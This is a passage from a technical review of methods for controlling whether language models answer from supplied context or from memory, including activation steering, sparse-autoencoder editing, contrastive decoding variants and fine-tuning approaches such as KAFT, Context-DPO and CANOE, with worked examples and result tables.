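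Showing that an unedited model uses this direction to make its choice is harder, because a direction trained to change the answer will change it whether or not the model normally relies on that direction. Minder and colleagues point to a correlation of 0.908, across versions of Llama, between pair accuracy and how far apart the two instructions put the value along the direction. That fits their reading, but it is only a correlation, over a small number of related models.

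In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tested this in four instruct models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They varied how confidently the prompt stated a false claim. The models followed the claim much more often when the prompt said "The grass is definitely purple" than when it called the same claim an unverified rumor. To find the direction, they computed the average difference in activations between confident and doubtful prompts. They used only true claims, on which context and memory agree, so the direction could not simply encode a conflict between the two.

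Adding this direction in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B raised the share of context answers on doubtful prompts from 14% to 76%. Subtracting it on confident prompts lowered the share from 90% to 6%. These results meet the usual standard for successful steering. Shih and colleagues then ran a stricter test, in which they swapped the naturally occurring values along the direction between matched confident and doubtful prompts, in eight layers, and left the rest of the state unchanged. This closed 68% of the gap in behavior in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, while random directions closed almost none of it.

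Each percentage is the shift in the doubtful prompts plus the shift in the confident ones, divided by the original gap. At 100%, the model would behave the same on both kinds of prompt, and at 200%, its behavior on the two would be fully exchanged. So the direction contributes to the unedited model's choice, but even in Qwen each swap moved behavior by only about a third of the gap on average.

The direction also transferred poorly between types of question. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned on those questions closed 57% of the gap, while one learned on color questions closed 9%, barely more than the best control at 4%. On color questions, the direction learned on colors closed 74% and the one learned on materials closed 21%. However, values taken from color prompts closed 68% of the gap on material questions when the researchers inserted them along the direction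 learned on materials.

A direction that can be used to detect a property does not necessarily control the model's choice either. In tests with facts about US states and about countries, a direction learned on one set distinguished confident from doubtful wording on the other almost perfectly. But changing the activations along that direction in any single layer shifted the choice of source by at most 4 percentage points, while changing the wording itself shifted it by 45 to 49.

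Shih and colleagues also added more directions per layer, which considerably strengthened the effect on new color questions. But pairs of directions built from shuffled labels did at least as well in all 99 trials. A strong effect on the answer therefore doesn't prove that a direction represents what the researchers intended.

These results weaken Minder and colleagues' suggestion that one fundamental direction governs the choice between context and memory. A model may have several, each tied to particular cues and tasks. The results don't refute their findings, since their direction did work across quite different datasets. They also varied an explicit instruction instead of the tone of a claim, and trained the direction for its effect on that choice.

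### Steering a few sparse features

A single direction in the residual stream can mix many properties. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024) introduces SpARE, a method that aims to edit more precisely with a sparse autoencoder and needs no fine-tuning of the language model. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a residual-stream vector as a sum of features from a very large dictionary. Only a few features are active at a time, and ideally each has one meaning.

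SpARE starts from conflict prompts and sorts them by what the model did, answering from the context or from memory. It keeps the features whose activity best predicts that choice (by mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another). Each selected feature goes into a context group or a memory group, with its average activity as a reference level. To push the model towards memory, SpARE computes two amounts for each feature:

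*z*⁻ = min(*z*, *z*_C) and *z*⁺ = max(*z*_M − *z*, 0).

Here *z* is the feature's current activity, and *z*_C and *z*_M are the reference levels for context and memory features, each set to zero for features outside its group. If a context feature has activity 2 and a reference level of 3, SpARE removes 2. If a memory feature has activity 1 and a reference level of 4, SpARE adds 3. The autoencoder converts the removed and added amounts into two vectors, which SpARE multiplies by a chosen strength. It then subtracts the first from the residual stream and adds the second. Swapping the groups pushes the model towards the context instead.

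Each part of this intervention matters. When Zhao and colleagues only removed features, the models gave neither answer. When they only added features, the results were worse than with no intervention. When they used the same fixed amounts on every prompt, the intervention had almost no effect.

The experiments tested Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B on NQ-Swap, the entity-substitution set, and on Macnoise, another set of questions with counterfactual passages. The table averages the exact-match scores over the three models. ActAdd is ordinary steering by vector addition. "Examples" means three worked examples in the prompt that show which source to use.

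| Average over three models (%) | Context answers, NQ-Swap | Context answers, Macnoise | Memory answers, NQ-Swap | Memory answers, Macnoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 43.4 | 63.7 | 25.1 | 19.5 |
| ActAdd | 48.8 | 67.4 | 32.3 | 27.8 |
| Context-aware decoding | 61.1 | 71.0 | 35.4 | 30.8 |
| Examples | 69.0 | 48.8 | 39.5 | 27.6 |
| SpARE | 73.6 | 89.2 | 45.1 | 33.9 |

SpARE scores best on every model and dataset, whether it pushes the model towards the context or towards memory. It beats context-aware decoding by 12 to 18 points when pushing towards the context and by 3 to 10 when pushing towards memory. The worked examples come closest to SpARE on NQ-Swap. For Gemma2-9B pushed towards memory, they trail by one point, a gap within the variation between runs. Even with SpARE, most attempts to make a model answer from memory failed.

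Zhao and colleagues compared SpARE with other steering methods, contrastive decoding and examples in the prompt, but not with a fine-tuned model. They note that SpARE needs a sparse autoencoder for the model being steered (they had to train their own for Llama2-7B), and that they don't know how well it works on long answers or questions that take several steps.

The advantage over prompting may not extend to other tasks. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes a way to label features using annotated datasets, which is similar to SpARE's selection by observed behavior. This method made sparse autoencoders much better at steering than earlier work had reported, but they were still not fully competitive with prompting on AxBench, a general benchmark for steering methods.

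### A steering vector against a fine-tuned model

The most direct comparison comes from *ContextFocus* (Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026), which includes a fine-tuned baseline. Its method aims only to make the model follow the context, and adds a vector equal to the average difference in activations between paired prompts. One prompt in each pair contains a context, a question and an instruction, in one of 20 wordings, to rely on the context, while the other contains only the question. The researchers averaged over 1,501 NQ-Swap examples, chose one layer per model and multiplied the vector by 2.

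This contrast is much less controlled than the one Minder and colleagues used. The prompts differ in instruction, length and whether they include a passage, so the vector mixes the effects of all three. Combining them seems to help. On NQ-Swap, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the context's answer 55.5% of the time without steering. A vector built by adding only the passage to the prompt raised this to 67.0%, one built by adding only the instruction raised it to 64.0%, and the combined vector raised it to 75.4%.

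The best layer for this model was 13. SpARE edits layers 13 to 16 of the closely related Llama3-8B, and Minder and colleagues identified layers 12 to 16. Three different methods thus point to roughly the same part of the network.

The main test used ConFiQA, a benchmark with three parts: simple questions, multi-step questions with one counterfactual, and multi-step questions with several. The comparison methods were Context-DPO, which fine-tunes a model to prefer context-based answers, and COIECD, a form of contrastive decoding. Anand and colleagues ran every method with a standard prompt and with an "opinion" prompt, which attributes the passage to someone called Bob and asks for the answer in Bob's opinion.

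| Context answers (%) | Llama-3.1-8B: simple | One counterfactual | Several | Mistral-7B: simple | One counterfactual | Several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 35.3 | 30.2 | 12.5 | 58.9 | 29.3 | 19.7 |
| COIECD | 35.5 | 34.1 | 14.8 | 62.1 | 32.9 | 25.9 |
| Context-DPO | 58.4 | 57.5 | 46.3 | 72.9 | 42.2 | 32.9 |
| ContextFocus | 70.9 | 54.5 | 53.3 | 67.8 | 40.5 | 35.1 |
| Opinion prompt alone | 70.4 | 36.9 | 30.0 | 66.3 | 42.0 | 37.1 |
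| Opinion prompt + COIECD | 69.7 | 41.9 | 36.6 | 71.0 | 45.0 | 42.5 |
| Opinion prompt + Context-DPO | 81.1 | 59.8 | 59.1 | 77.4 | 57.3 | 56.9 |
| Opinion prompt + ContextFocus | 77.5 | 48.9 | 48.6 | 75.1 | 51.4 | 50.6 |

With the standard prompt, steering scores higher in three columns and fine-tuning in the other three. With the opinion prompt, the fine-tuned model scores higher in all six, by 2 to 11 points. Anand and colleagues describe their method as complementary to prompting. Adding steering to the opinion prompt improves on the prompt alone in every column, but in Llama the combination did worse than steering alone on both kinds of multi-step question.

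ContextFocus has a better memorization ratio than Context-DPO in seven of the twelve comparisons, including all six with Llama. But the ratio leaves out answers that match neither the context nor the model's memory. With the opinion prompt and several counterfactuals, steered Llama gave 48.6% context answers and 10.3% memory answers, so at least 41% of its responses matched neither, compared with about 24% for Context-DPO. Part of the improvement in the ratio comes from replacing memory answers with answers that match neither source.

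The comparison favors fine-tuning in one respect, because Context-DPO trained on 13,500 examples from ConFiQA itself, while ContextFocus took its steering vector from a different dataset. ContextFocus's results on ConFiQA are therefore evidence of transfer. Oddly, vectors computed from ConFiQA's training examples did worse in a separate experiment with Llama, scoring 55% on simple questions and 26% on those with several counterfactuals. Using 13,500 examples instead of 1,500 made no difference. If the settings were otherwise the same, the kind of example matters far more to a steering vector than the number of examples.

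Steering also took less computation, mostly because it used fewer examples. Computing the vector took 0.22 hours on an A100 processor with 1,500 examples, while Context-DPO took 5.58 hours with 13,500. With the same number of examples, steering was two to three times faster. In use, the steered model ran as fast as an ordinary one, while COIECD took about three to four times as long.

Anand and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is much larger than most models studied in this field. Steering raised the share of answers that followed the context from 47% to 66% on simple questions and from 29% to 41% on questions with several counterfactuals. But the opinion prompt alone reached 64% and 51%, and adding steering to it raised those figures by 11 and 3 points. They did not run Context-DPO on a model of this size.

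The steering multiplier needs tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B, raising it from 0 to 2 increased context answers from 36% to 71%, but at 4 they fell to 24% as the model began to repeat itself. Using the same multiplier for all inputs also steers the model on questions the context can't answer. In one example from Anand and colleagues, the context describes the first Harry Potter book and the question is about a prophecy in the fifth. The unsteered model answered at length from memory, while the steered model replied that the text contained no prophecy. Anand and colleagues regard this as the right behavior because the answer stays within the supplied text. A user who wanted to know about the prophecy would see it as a failure of robustness to irrelevant context. ConFiQA can't be used to measure how common this is, because its passages always supply an answer.

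## How does contrastive decoding favour the context?

Unlike pruning and steering, contrastive decoding changes only the output probabilities. It runs the model with and without the context, then adjusts the probabilities by comparing the two runs. The basic form requires no training.

Shi, Han and colleagues introduced the best-known version, context-aware decoding, in *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023). If *p*_c is a token's probability with the context and *p*₀ its probability without it, the token's new score is

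(1 + *a*) log *p*_c − *a* log *p*₀.

Exponentiating the scores and rescaling them to sum to one gives the new probabilities. This amounts to multiplying *p*_c by (*p*_c / *p*₀)ᵃ, so a token gains probability if the context made it more likely and loses probability if the context made it less likely. *a* sets the strength of this effect, and *a* = 0 is ordinary decoding.

Suppose the prompt contains the sentence "The capital of France is London", and the model gives "London" probability 0.4 and "Paris" 0.5. Ordinary decoding would choose "Paris". Without the sentence, the probabilities are 0.01 for "London" and 0.9 for "Paris", so the context has made "London" 40 times as likely. At *a* = 1, "London" scores 0.4² / 0.01 = 16 and "Paris" scores 0.5² / 0.9 ≈ 0.28. When these two scores are rescaled to sum to 1, "London" has a probability of about 98%. At *a* = 0.5 it would have 87%, and any *a*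 above about 0.05 puts it ahead.

The method worked well on the models of 2023. On NQ-Swap, the entity-substitution set, Shi and colleagues used *a* = 1 and raised the share of LLaMA-30B's answers that matched the context from 9.6% to 37.7%. On MemoTrap's proverbs, where the instruction serves as the context, the same model's accuracy rose from 25.8% to 50.6%. With *a* = 0.5, news summaries also became more faithful to their articles in all eight models tested. Among OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, larger models gained more on both conflict tests.

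### How an irrelevant passage can change a right answer

The rule has no effect if a passage leaves the probabilities unchanged, but an irrelevant passage usually changes them a little. Suppose a passage about a trade fair in London lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.9 to 0.8 and raises that of "London" from 0.01 to 0.1. Ordinary decoding still favours "Paris" by eight to one. At *a* = 1, "London" gets 0.1² / 0.01 = 1 and "Paris" gets 0.8² / 0.9 ≈ 0.71, so the answer changes to "London", with a probability of 58%.

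*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) tested this with distractor passages, which mention something of the right type but don't contain the answer. For example, a model is asked when the US normalised relations with China (January 1, 1979) and given a passage about a major announcement in 1978. Given the same distractor passages, three instruction-tuned models were 10 to 25 percentage points less accurate with context-aware decoding than with ordinary decoding when answers were scored by exact match, and 12 to 28 points less accurate when a language model judged them.

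Context-aware decoding can produce a wrong answer even when the passage supports the model's own correct one. In one of Tao and Agrawal's examples, the question is who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model already knew the answer, Michael Gambon, and the passage named him, but context-aware decoding answered Richard Harris, the first actor. The method favours tokens whose probability rises when the passage is added, and the probability of a name the model already expects can rise only a little.

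### Versions that adjust the correction

COIECD tries to detect a conflict before correcting for it. In *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024) assume that a model could itself have written a passage that agrees with its memory. When the context agrees with the model's memory, a token's surprise with the context, −log *p*_c, should therefore stay close to the entropy (average surprise) of the model's predictions without the context. They compute the difference between the two for every token, rescale the differences and flag the tokens at either extreme.

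The entropy is the same for every token at a given step, so it cancels out in the rescaling. At Yuan and colleagues' settings, the test then flags every plausible token with more than a quarter of the top token's probability, provided there are at least two. Flagged tokens get the context-aware score with *a* = 1, and the other plausible tokens keep their ordinary probability with the context.

In the conflict example, 0.4 is more than a quarter of 0.5, so COIECD applies the correction and answers "London". With the trade-fair passage, 0.1 is less than a quarter of 0.8, so it changes nothing and answers "Paris". In effect, COIECD tests whether the model is uncertain after reading the context. It therefore leaves an outdated answer uncorrected if the model stays confident in it, and applies the full correction if an irrelevant passage leaves the model uncertain.

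Other versions vary the strength of the contrast. AdaCAD sets *a* at each step to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which measures how far apart they are on a scale from 0 to 1. ACD, from *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts* (2024), weights the two distributions by the model's uncertainty, so a passage has more influence the more certain it makes the model. This guards against noise, but it can also weaken a genuine update that leaves the model uncertain between two answers.

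Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, put most of these methods into one formula:

*q* ∝ *p*₀^(1−*t*) × *p*_c^*t*.

At *t* = 0 the model answers from memory alone, and at *t* = 1 it decodes normally with the context. Context-aware decoding sets *t* = 1 + *a*, so it always extrapolates beyond the model's distribution with the context. Jiang and colleagues' method, ARR, can set *t* above or below 1. If the highest probability in the run with the context exceeds the highest in the run without it, *t* is 1 plus the divergence. Otherwise, *t* is 1 minus the divergence.

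Applied to the two examples, and counting all other words as one, the methods give these answers:

| | Context says London is the capital | Irrelevant passage mentions London |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | Paris, 56% | Paris, 89% |
| Context-aware decoding (*a* = 1) | London, 98% | London, 58% |
| COIECD | London, 98% | Paris, 89% |
| AdaCAD | London, 67% | Paris, 88% |
| ARR | Paris, 76% | Paris, 90% |

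ARR keeps "Paris" in both cases because the model was more confident without the context. "Paris" is the right answer if the sentence about London is a hoax, but not if the capital has moved.

### Do the adaptive versions work?

Yuan and colleagues split ordinary question sets by whether the passage conflicted with the model's stored knowledge. On Natural Questions with LLaMA2-13B, context-aware decoding raised accuracy on conflicts from 38.5% to 40.5% but lowered it on the other questions from 73.1% to 67.5%. COIECD kept most of the gain and avoided most of the loss, scoring 39.9% on conflicts and 72.4% on the other questions. With passages from a real search system, on questions where the model lacked the answer, ordinary decoding and COIECD both scored 16.8%, and context-aware decoding scored 16.2%.

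Jiang and colleagues' results are much less favorable. They checked each model's memory, then tested the model in three situations: a wrong memory with a correct passage, a correct memory with a false passage, and a correct memory with a correct passage. The table gives exact-match scores averaged over four base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

| Correct answers (%) | Only the passage is right | Only memory is right | Both are right |
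|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 81.7 | 3.1 | 81.8 |
| Context-aware decoding | 46.0 | 0.4 | 38.8 |
| COIECD | 65.3 | 1.1 | 62.1 |
| AdaCAD | 77.3 | 2.0 | 76.8 |
| ARR | 83.3 | 22.1 | 85.2 |

With ordinary decoding, the model almost always followed a false passage here, so contrastive decoding could do little to increase its reliance on the context. ARR was the only method that preserved a correct memory with any regularity, and it still failed more than three-quarters of the time.

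Context-aware decoding does surprisingly badly when the passage is right. Much of the damage is to the form of the answer. The rule also applies to the token that ends the answer, and exaggerating a small preference for stopping or continuing makes a model stop early or run on. Llama3-8B copied whole sentences from the passage, Qwen2.5-7B cut "Greenland shark" to "Greenland", and Mistral-7B produced rows of underscores. An exact-match test counts all of these as wrong.

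Such details may explain why the papers' results differ. With Llama2-13B on Natural Questions, Jiang and colleagues report that context-aware decoding lowered accuracy from 46.5% to 30.4%. Yuan and colleagues report almost the same starting score for that model and a small rise, to 46.8%. Tao and Agrawal found that a single setting can change accuracy this much. CoCoA, another adaptive version, by default stops the model from ending its answer early. Removing this restriction raised Ministral-3-8B's accuracy from 22% to 63% on passages that restate the right answer.

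Tao and Agrawal's results with their own method, NWCAD, raise a more basic doubt about contrasting the two runs, because most of the method's benefit came from choosing between them. At each token, NWCAD uses the run without the context if that run is confident and the two runs are similar. Otherwise it uses the run with the context, unless that run is unsure, in which case it applies a contrastive rule. It applied this rule to only 1 to 2% of tokens, and leaving the rule out changed accuracy by at most one point in a test with 100 questions from each of four sets.

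It is less clear how well NWCAD resists distractors, because the paper's figures differ. With NWCAD, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on distractor passages is 66% in the main results but 31% in the 100-question test, where the model scored 50% without context.

### Smaller gains on instruction-tuned models

Contrastive decoding often improves instruction-tuned models less than others, but this depends on the model. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the two instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 models gained only 2 and 4 points on NQ-Swap, while the other six models gained 14 to 28. But the FLAN-T5 models had less room to improve, because they already scored above 70% and their training had included the original questions.

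Tao and Agrawal's newer models started lower, at 50 to 52%, and still gained nothing on NQ-Swap when scored by exact match. They gained about 2 to 6 points when a language model judged the answers. But context-aware decoding clearly helped LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on one of the multiple-choice sets in the IRCAN experiments.

The ACD paper suggests that the difficulty arises partly because an instruction-tuned model may open with "According to the given context" when the prompt includes a passage, but answer directly when it doesn't. The method then compares the probability of "According" with that of "Paris", so the comparison reveals little about which capital the context supports.

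### The cost of the second run

Contrastive decoding runs the model twice for each token, once with the context and once without it. The prompt without the context is shorter, but each new token still passes through every layer. The ACD paper and Yuan and colleagues both put the computation at twice that of ordinary decoding, though Anand and colleagues measured a larger slowdown for COIECD. These methods also need the model's probabilities, so they don't work with a commercial service that returns only text.

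### Steering a large model with two small ones

A large model may be so confident in its memory that its two runs hardly differ. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, therefore take the contrast from two smaller models. They fine-tune one to answer from the context and the other to answer from memory, using 7,568 examples each. All three models then receive the same prompt, including the context, and the large model's scores change to

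large model + *a* × (context-following model − memory-following model).

The method leaves the large model's weights unchanged but depends on fine-tuning, so it combines the two approaches. Wang and colleagues used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to steer two instruction-tuned models with 70 and 72 billion. The table shows the share of answers that follow the context, weighted towards harder conflicts, on questions from the MuSiQue and PopQA datasets.

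| Weighted context answers (%) | Llama-3-70B, MuSiQue | Llama-3-70B, PopQA | Qwen2.5-72B, MuSiQue | Qwen2.5-72B, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 38.1 | 34.3 | 42.6 | 43.6 |
| Prompt | 53.1 | 57.1 | 52.3 | 54.6 |
| Context-aware decoding | 37.0 | 32.7 | 67.7 | 67.8 |
| COIECD | 38.4 | 34.8 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| Proxy models | 66.7 | 66.2 | 89.3 | 92.2 |

Context-aware decoding helped Qwen a great deal but did not help Llama, although both are instruction-tuned and about the same size. COIECD had almost no effect on either model, as one would expect if they are rarely uncertain about the next token.

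A negative *a* makes the large model rely more on its memory. With *a* at −2, the MuSiQue score fell by 16 points for Llama and 33 for Qwen. Proxies with 3 billion parameters worked about as well as those with 7 billion, but proxies with 0.5 billion had little effect. The method also worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo, although Wang and colleagues could reweight only the five most likely tokens.

The test was easy in one respect, because each question offered two options, the context's answer and the memory answer, and weakening one automatically favored the other. Wang and colleagues did not compare their method with fine-tuning the large model itself.

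### Boosting the words in the source

*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) raises the scores of tokens that appear in the context, an idea borrowed from methods for watermarking text. The simplest version adds a fixed amount to the score of every such token. In the conflict example, adding 1 to the score of "London" multiplies its odds against "Paris" by about 2.7 and gives it a probability of 68%. But if the passage also mentions Paris, both words get the same boost and the odds between them don't change.

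A second version gives a larger boost when the context changes the model's first prediction more. A third divides the boost among the words according to the model's attention to them and their similarity in meaning to the rest of the source. The fixed version needs no second run, and the other two need one only at the start of the answer.

How the third version compares with context-aware decoding depends on whether the context conflicts with the model's memory. On NQ-Synth, where the two agree, the third version did better on all three models tested, by 7 to 16 points. On NQ-Swap, where they conflict, it did worse on all three. Llama3-8B, for example, scored 32% with the third version, 58% with context-aware decoding and 87% with AdaCAD. The third version may do worse on conflicts because boosting the source's words doesn't directly lower the score of the memory answer.

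On summaries, the second version had higher factual-consistency scores than context-aware decoding in five of six comparisons. The main results don't include ordinary decoding, so we can't tell from them how much the boost itself adds. In the same results, COIECD scores only 1.5 to 6.3% on NQ-Swap, which is hard to reconcile with the 68% that Yuan and colleagues report on a similar substitution test.

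Zhang and colleagues say context-aware decoding adds about 0.001% to the computation of an ordinary step, but that figure can't include its second run of the model. The times they measured are more useful. On one set of news articles, the fixed boost took 1.4 seconds per summary, the second version 2.0 and COIECD 3.2. The third version took 10.4 seconds because it recomputes the attention scores at every step.

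## How does fine-tuning teach a model to follow its context?

Contrastive decoding pays for every answer with a second run of the model. Fine-tuning does its work once, in advance. It gives the model a prompt and a target answer, measures how unlikely the model finds that answer, and adjusts the weights to make it more likely. For a question *q*, a context *c* and a target *y*, the usual loss is

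−log *P*(*y* | *q*, *c*).

This loss depends only on the answer, not on where the model got it. If a passage names Paris as the capital of France and the target is "Paris", the model can lower the loss by reading the passage or by recalling the fact. Context-faithful fine-tuning therefore needs examples in which the passage and the recalled fact lead to different answers.

### Four kinds of context for one question

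Li, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, built such examples for a method they call knowledge-aware fine-tuning, or KAFT. They wanted a relevant context to override the model's memory, and memory to override an irrelevant context. A context counts as relevant only if it implies an answer to the question, so a passage on the right topic can still be irrelevant. If *M* is the original model and *M*′ the fine-tuned one, the aim is

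*M*′(*c*, *q*) = *a* if the context is relevant, and *M*′(*c*, *q*) = *M*(*q*) if it is not,

where *a* is the answer that the context supports. With an irrelevant context, the target is whatever the original model answered without any context, even if that was wrong. Suppose a model wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Its training targets would be:

| Kind of context | Example | Target answer |
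|---|---|---|
| Relevant | "Canberra is the capital of Australia." | Canberra (from context) |
| Counterfactual | "Melbourne is the capital of Australia." | Melbourne (from context) |
| Irrelevant | A passage about Australian cricket | Sydney (irrelevant context) |
| Empty | None | Sydney (empty context) |

The note in brackets is part of the target, so the model also learns to report whether it used the context.

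The model is trained to answer "Sydney" because, if the target beside the cricket passage were "Canberra", it could lower the loss only by learning the fact and disregarding the passage. Many question-answering datasets pair some correct answers with irrelevant passages, because a search system supplied the passages and nobody checked that each one supports the answer. With enough of these examples, the model learns to disregard passages in general. Leaving out irrelevant passages makes the model rely on passages too much, because it never learns to ignore irrelevant ones.

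Li and colleagues measured the first effect by training models on data that varied in quality and contained no counterfactual passages. They checked by hand how often passages from TriviaQA, one of their four source datasets, failed to support the target answer. They then tested how often the trained models followed a context that contradicted their memory.

| Training data | Unsupported answers in the TriviaQA part | Context answers, PaLM 62B | Context answers, T5 11B |
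|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer as the target for every passage | 63% | 15% | 37% |
| Passage must contain the answer | 35% | 20% | 51% |
| Stricter filter | 5% | 33% | 54% |
| No TriviaQA | 0% | 52% | 69% |

Training on cleaner data more than tripled how much PaLM 62B relied on its context, although none of the training passages was counterfactual. The training data for the last row also omits a whole dataset, so data quality may not explain all of the final change.

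For the full method, Li and colleagues added counterfactual passages, in which a plausible substitute replaces the answer. They fine-tuned five Google models on questions from the four datasets, including multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank and reading-comprehension questions. The models were T5 with 3 and 11 billion parameters and PaLM with 8, 62 and 540 billion. The largest was far bigger than the models in most later studies.

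When a context contradicted a fact that all five models knew, PaLM 540B gave the context's answer 24 times as often after KAFT as after ordinary fine-tuning on noisy data. The ordinary fine-tuned model must therefore have followed the context in at most about 4% of cases. After KAFT, the model also avoided taking its answer from an irrelevant passage 6 times as often as after noisy fine-tuning, and 1.6 times as often as the original model. Performance with ordinary passages stayed about the same.

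Training on false passages could also have taught the models false facts. Li and colleagues asked PaLM 540B the counterfactual training questions without a context. It gave the false answers 0.6% of the time before training and 0.7% after.

These results come from two model families that are long out of date, and the tests stayed close to the training data. The irrelevant passages came from SQuAD 2.0, another of the four training datasets, and every test was question answering. The robustness test also counts any answer not taken from the passage as a success, even if it is wrong. One question asks how British art has survived in Normandy, but the passage describes how Norman art survives in Britain. The other models answered "stonework or metalwork", from the passage, while the KAFT model answered "In museums (irrelevant context)". Each new model also needs its own dataset, because the training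 targets for irrelevant passages are that model's own answers.

### Preferring a faithful answer to a stubborn one

KAFT trains a model only on the answers it should give. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) adds answers it should avoid, using direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response.

One of the questions asks for the head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore holds citizenship. The context falsely makes him a citizen of the United States and names Željko Komšić as its head of state. The faithful response follows these claims step by step and ends with Komšić. The stubborn response starts from Moore's real citizenship and ends with Charles III.

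For a prompt *x* with faithful response *y*_f and stubborn response *y*_s, the loss is

−log σ( *β* log [π(*y*_f | *x*) / π₀(*y*_f | *x*)] − *β* log [π(*y*_s | *x*) / π₀(*y*_s | *x*)] ),

averaged over all pairs. Here π gives the probabilities of the model in training and π₀ those of a frozen copy from before training. The constant *β* controls how far the model may move from that copy, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

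At the start of training the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Suppose *β* is 1 and training doubles the probability of the faithful response and halves that of the stubborn one. The difference in brackets is then log 4, σ of that is 0.8, and the loss falls to about 0.22. Because the loss depends only on this difference, it also falls when both responses become less likely, as long as the stubborn one's probability shrinks by a larger factor.

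The pairs come from ConFiQA, the benchmark Anand and colleagues used to compare steering with this method. Bi and colleagues built it from about 30,000 facts in Wikidata, a public database. A language model wrote a true description of each person or thing, and a program then replaced the names. Each of the benchmark's three parts has 6,000 questions, and in the hardest part every fact is altered.

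The replacement can obviously garble a passage. In a published example about an Indian film, the program changed "Set in the streets of Mumbai" to "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai", probably because it matched "in" as an abbreviation of India. A model trained on such passages learns to follow text that a careful reader would distrust.

The gains on ConFiQA were large in all four models:

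| Context answers (%) | Simple: before | After | One altered fact: before | After | All facts altered: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5 | 92.3 | 45.4 | 54.3 | 38.8 | 52.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8 | 69.7 | 30.6 | 54.6 | 21.7 | 48.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 78.6 | 21.7 | 48.7 | 14.1 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 | 74.3 | 21.7 | 61.2 | 10.0 | 54.9 |

Bi and colleagues describe these as improvements of 35% to 280%. Those figures are relative increases, and the largest is high largely because Qwen2 started at 10% on the hardest part. The average gain per model ranges from 18 to 45 percentage points.

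Prompting sometimes worked almost as well as fine-tuning. With the opinion prompt that Anand and colleagues also used, Llama-2-7B without fine-tuning came within about two points of the fine-tuned model on both multi-step parts, though it trailed by 15 on simple questions. The same prompt made Llama-3-8B answer from the context less often on all three parts.

Two further tests used formats that differed from the training data. On Natural Questions with substituted entities, training raised the share of responses containing the context's answer from 51–61% to 89–98%. The scoring was looser, because a response counted even if it also gave the original answer. Before training, Llama-3-8B mentioned the context's answer in 61% of its responses and the original answer in 70%, so at least 30% mentioned both.

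MQuAKE, the other test, presents the new fact in a short editing instruction instead of a passage. With one worked example in the prompt, accuracy rose by 5 to 21 points. The skill therefore carried over to other ways of presenting a false claim, but both tests still required the model to accept the claim.

It is less clear that the gains come from the preference pairs. Bi and colleagues also used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train models on the faithful responses alone, which raised context answers by about two points at most. They conclude that supervised training doesn't teach models to follow the context in general.

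*ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper, casts doubt on this. It compared both kinds of training on Llama-3-8B. On simple ConFiQA questions, supervised fine-tuning reached 78% and Context-DPO 82%. On the two multi-step parts, supervised fine-tuning was ahead, by 61% to 59% and by 62% to 58%. The weak result in the original paper therefore probably reflects how the supervised training was run rather than a limit of the method.

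### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Both of these methods give the model finished responses to imitate or avoid. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and receives a reward for the good ones. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning in a method called CANOE.

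They had GPT-4o write 10,000 short questions and passages from Wikidata facts, so that a program could check each answer against the database entry. There are four kinds of task:

- 2,000 passages state a true answer directly.
- 2,000 require two to four steps of reasoning.
- 1,000 mix the passage for a multi-step question with unrelated passages, in random order.
- 5,000 are counterfactual versions of these three kinds.

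For each question the model writes out its reasoning, then an answer in full sentences, then an answer of a few words. It can earn up to three points:

*R* = *R*_accuracy + *R*_proxy + *R*_format.

The accuracy point requires the short answer to match the target exactly, and the format point requires all three parts to be present and marked. To test the long answer, the program replaces the passage with it and asks the model the question again. It awards the proxy point if the model gives the right short answer.

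The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write seven responses to each question and compares their rewards. Suppose the passage gives London as the capital of France. Four responses give "London" in both forms and earn 3 points each, while three give "Paris" and earn only the format point. The average is about 2.1, so the update makes the "London" responses more likely and the "Paris" responses less likely. If all seven earned the same reward, the comparison would not change the model.

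The proxy reward addresses a failure that Si and colleagues saw when they rewarded only short answers. The model learned to copy a few words from the passage whatever the task. When they asked it to summarize an article about a comedy club, it wrote only "Comedy clubs". GPT-4o rated the quality of this model's longer responses at 23.5 out of 100, compared with 64.3 for the unmodified model and 79.7 for CANOE.

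The proxy reward checks that the long answer contains the right fact, but not that the passage supports the rest of the answer.

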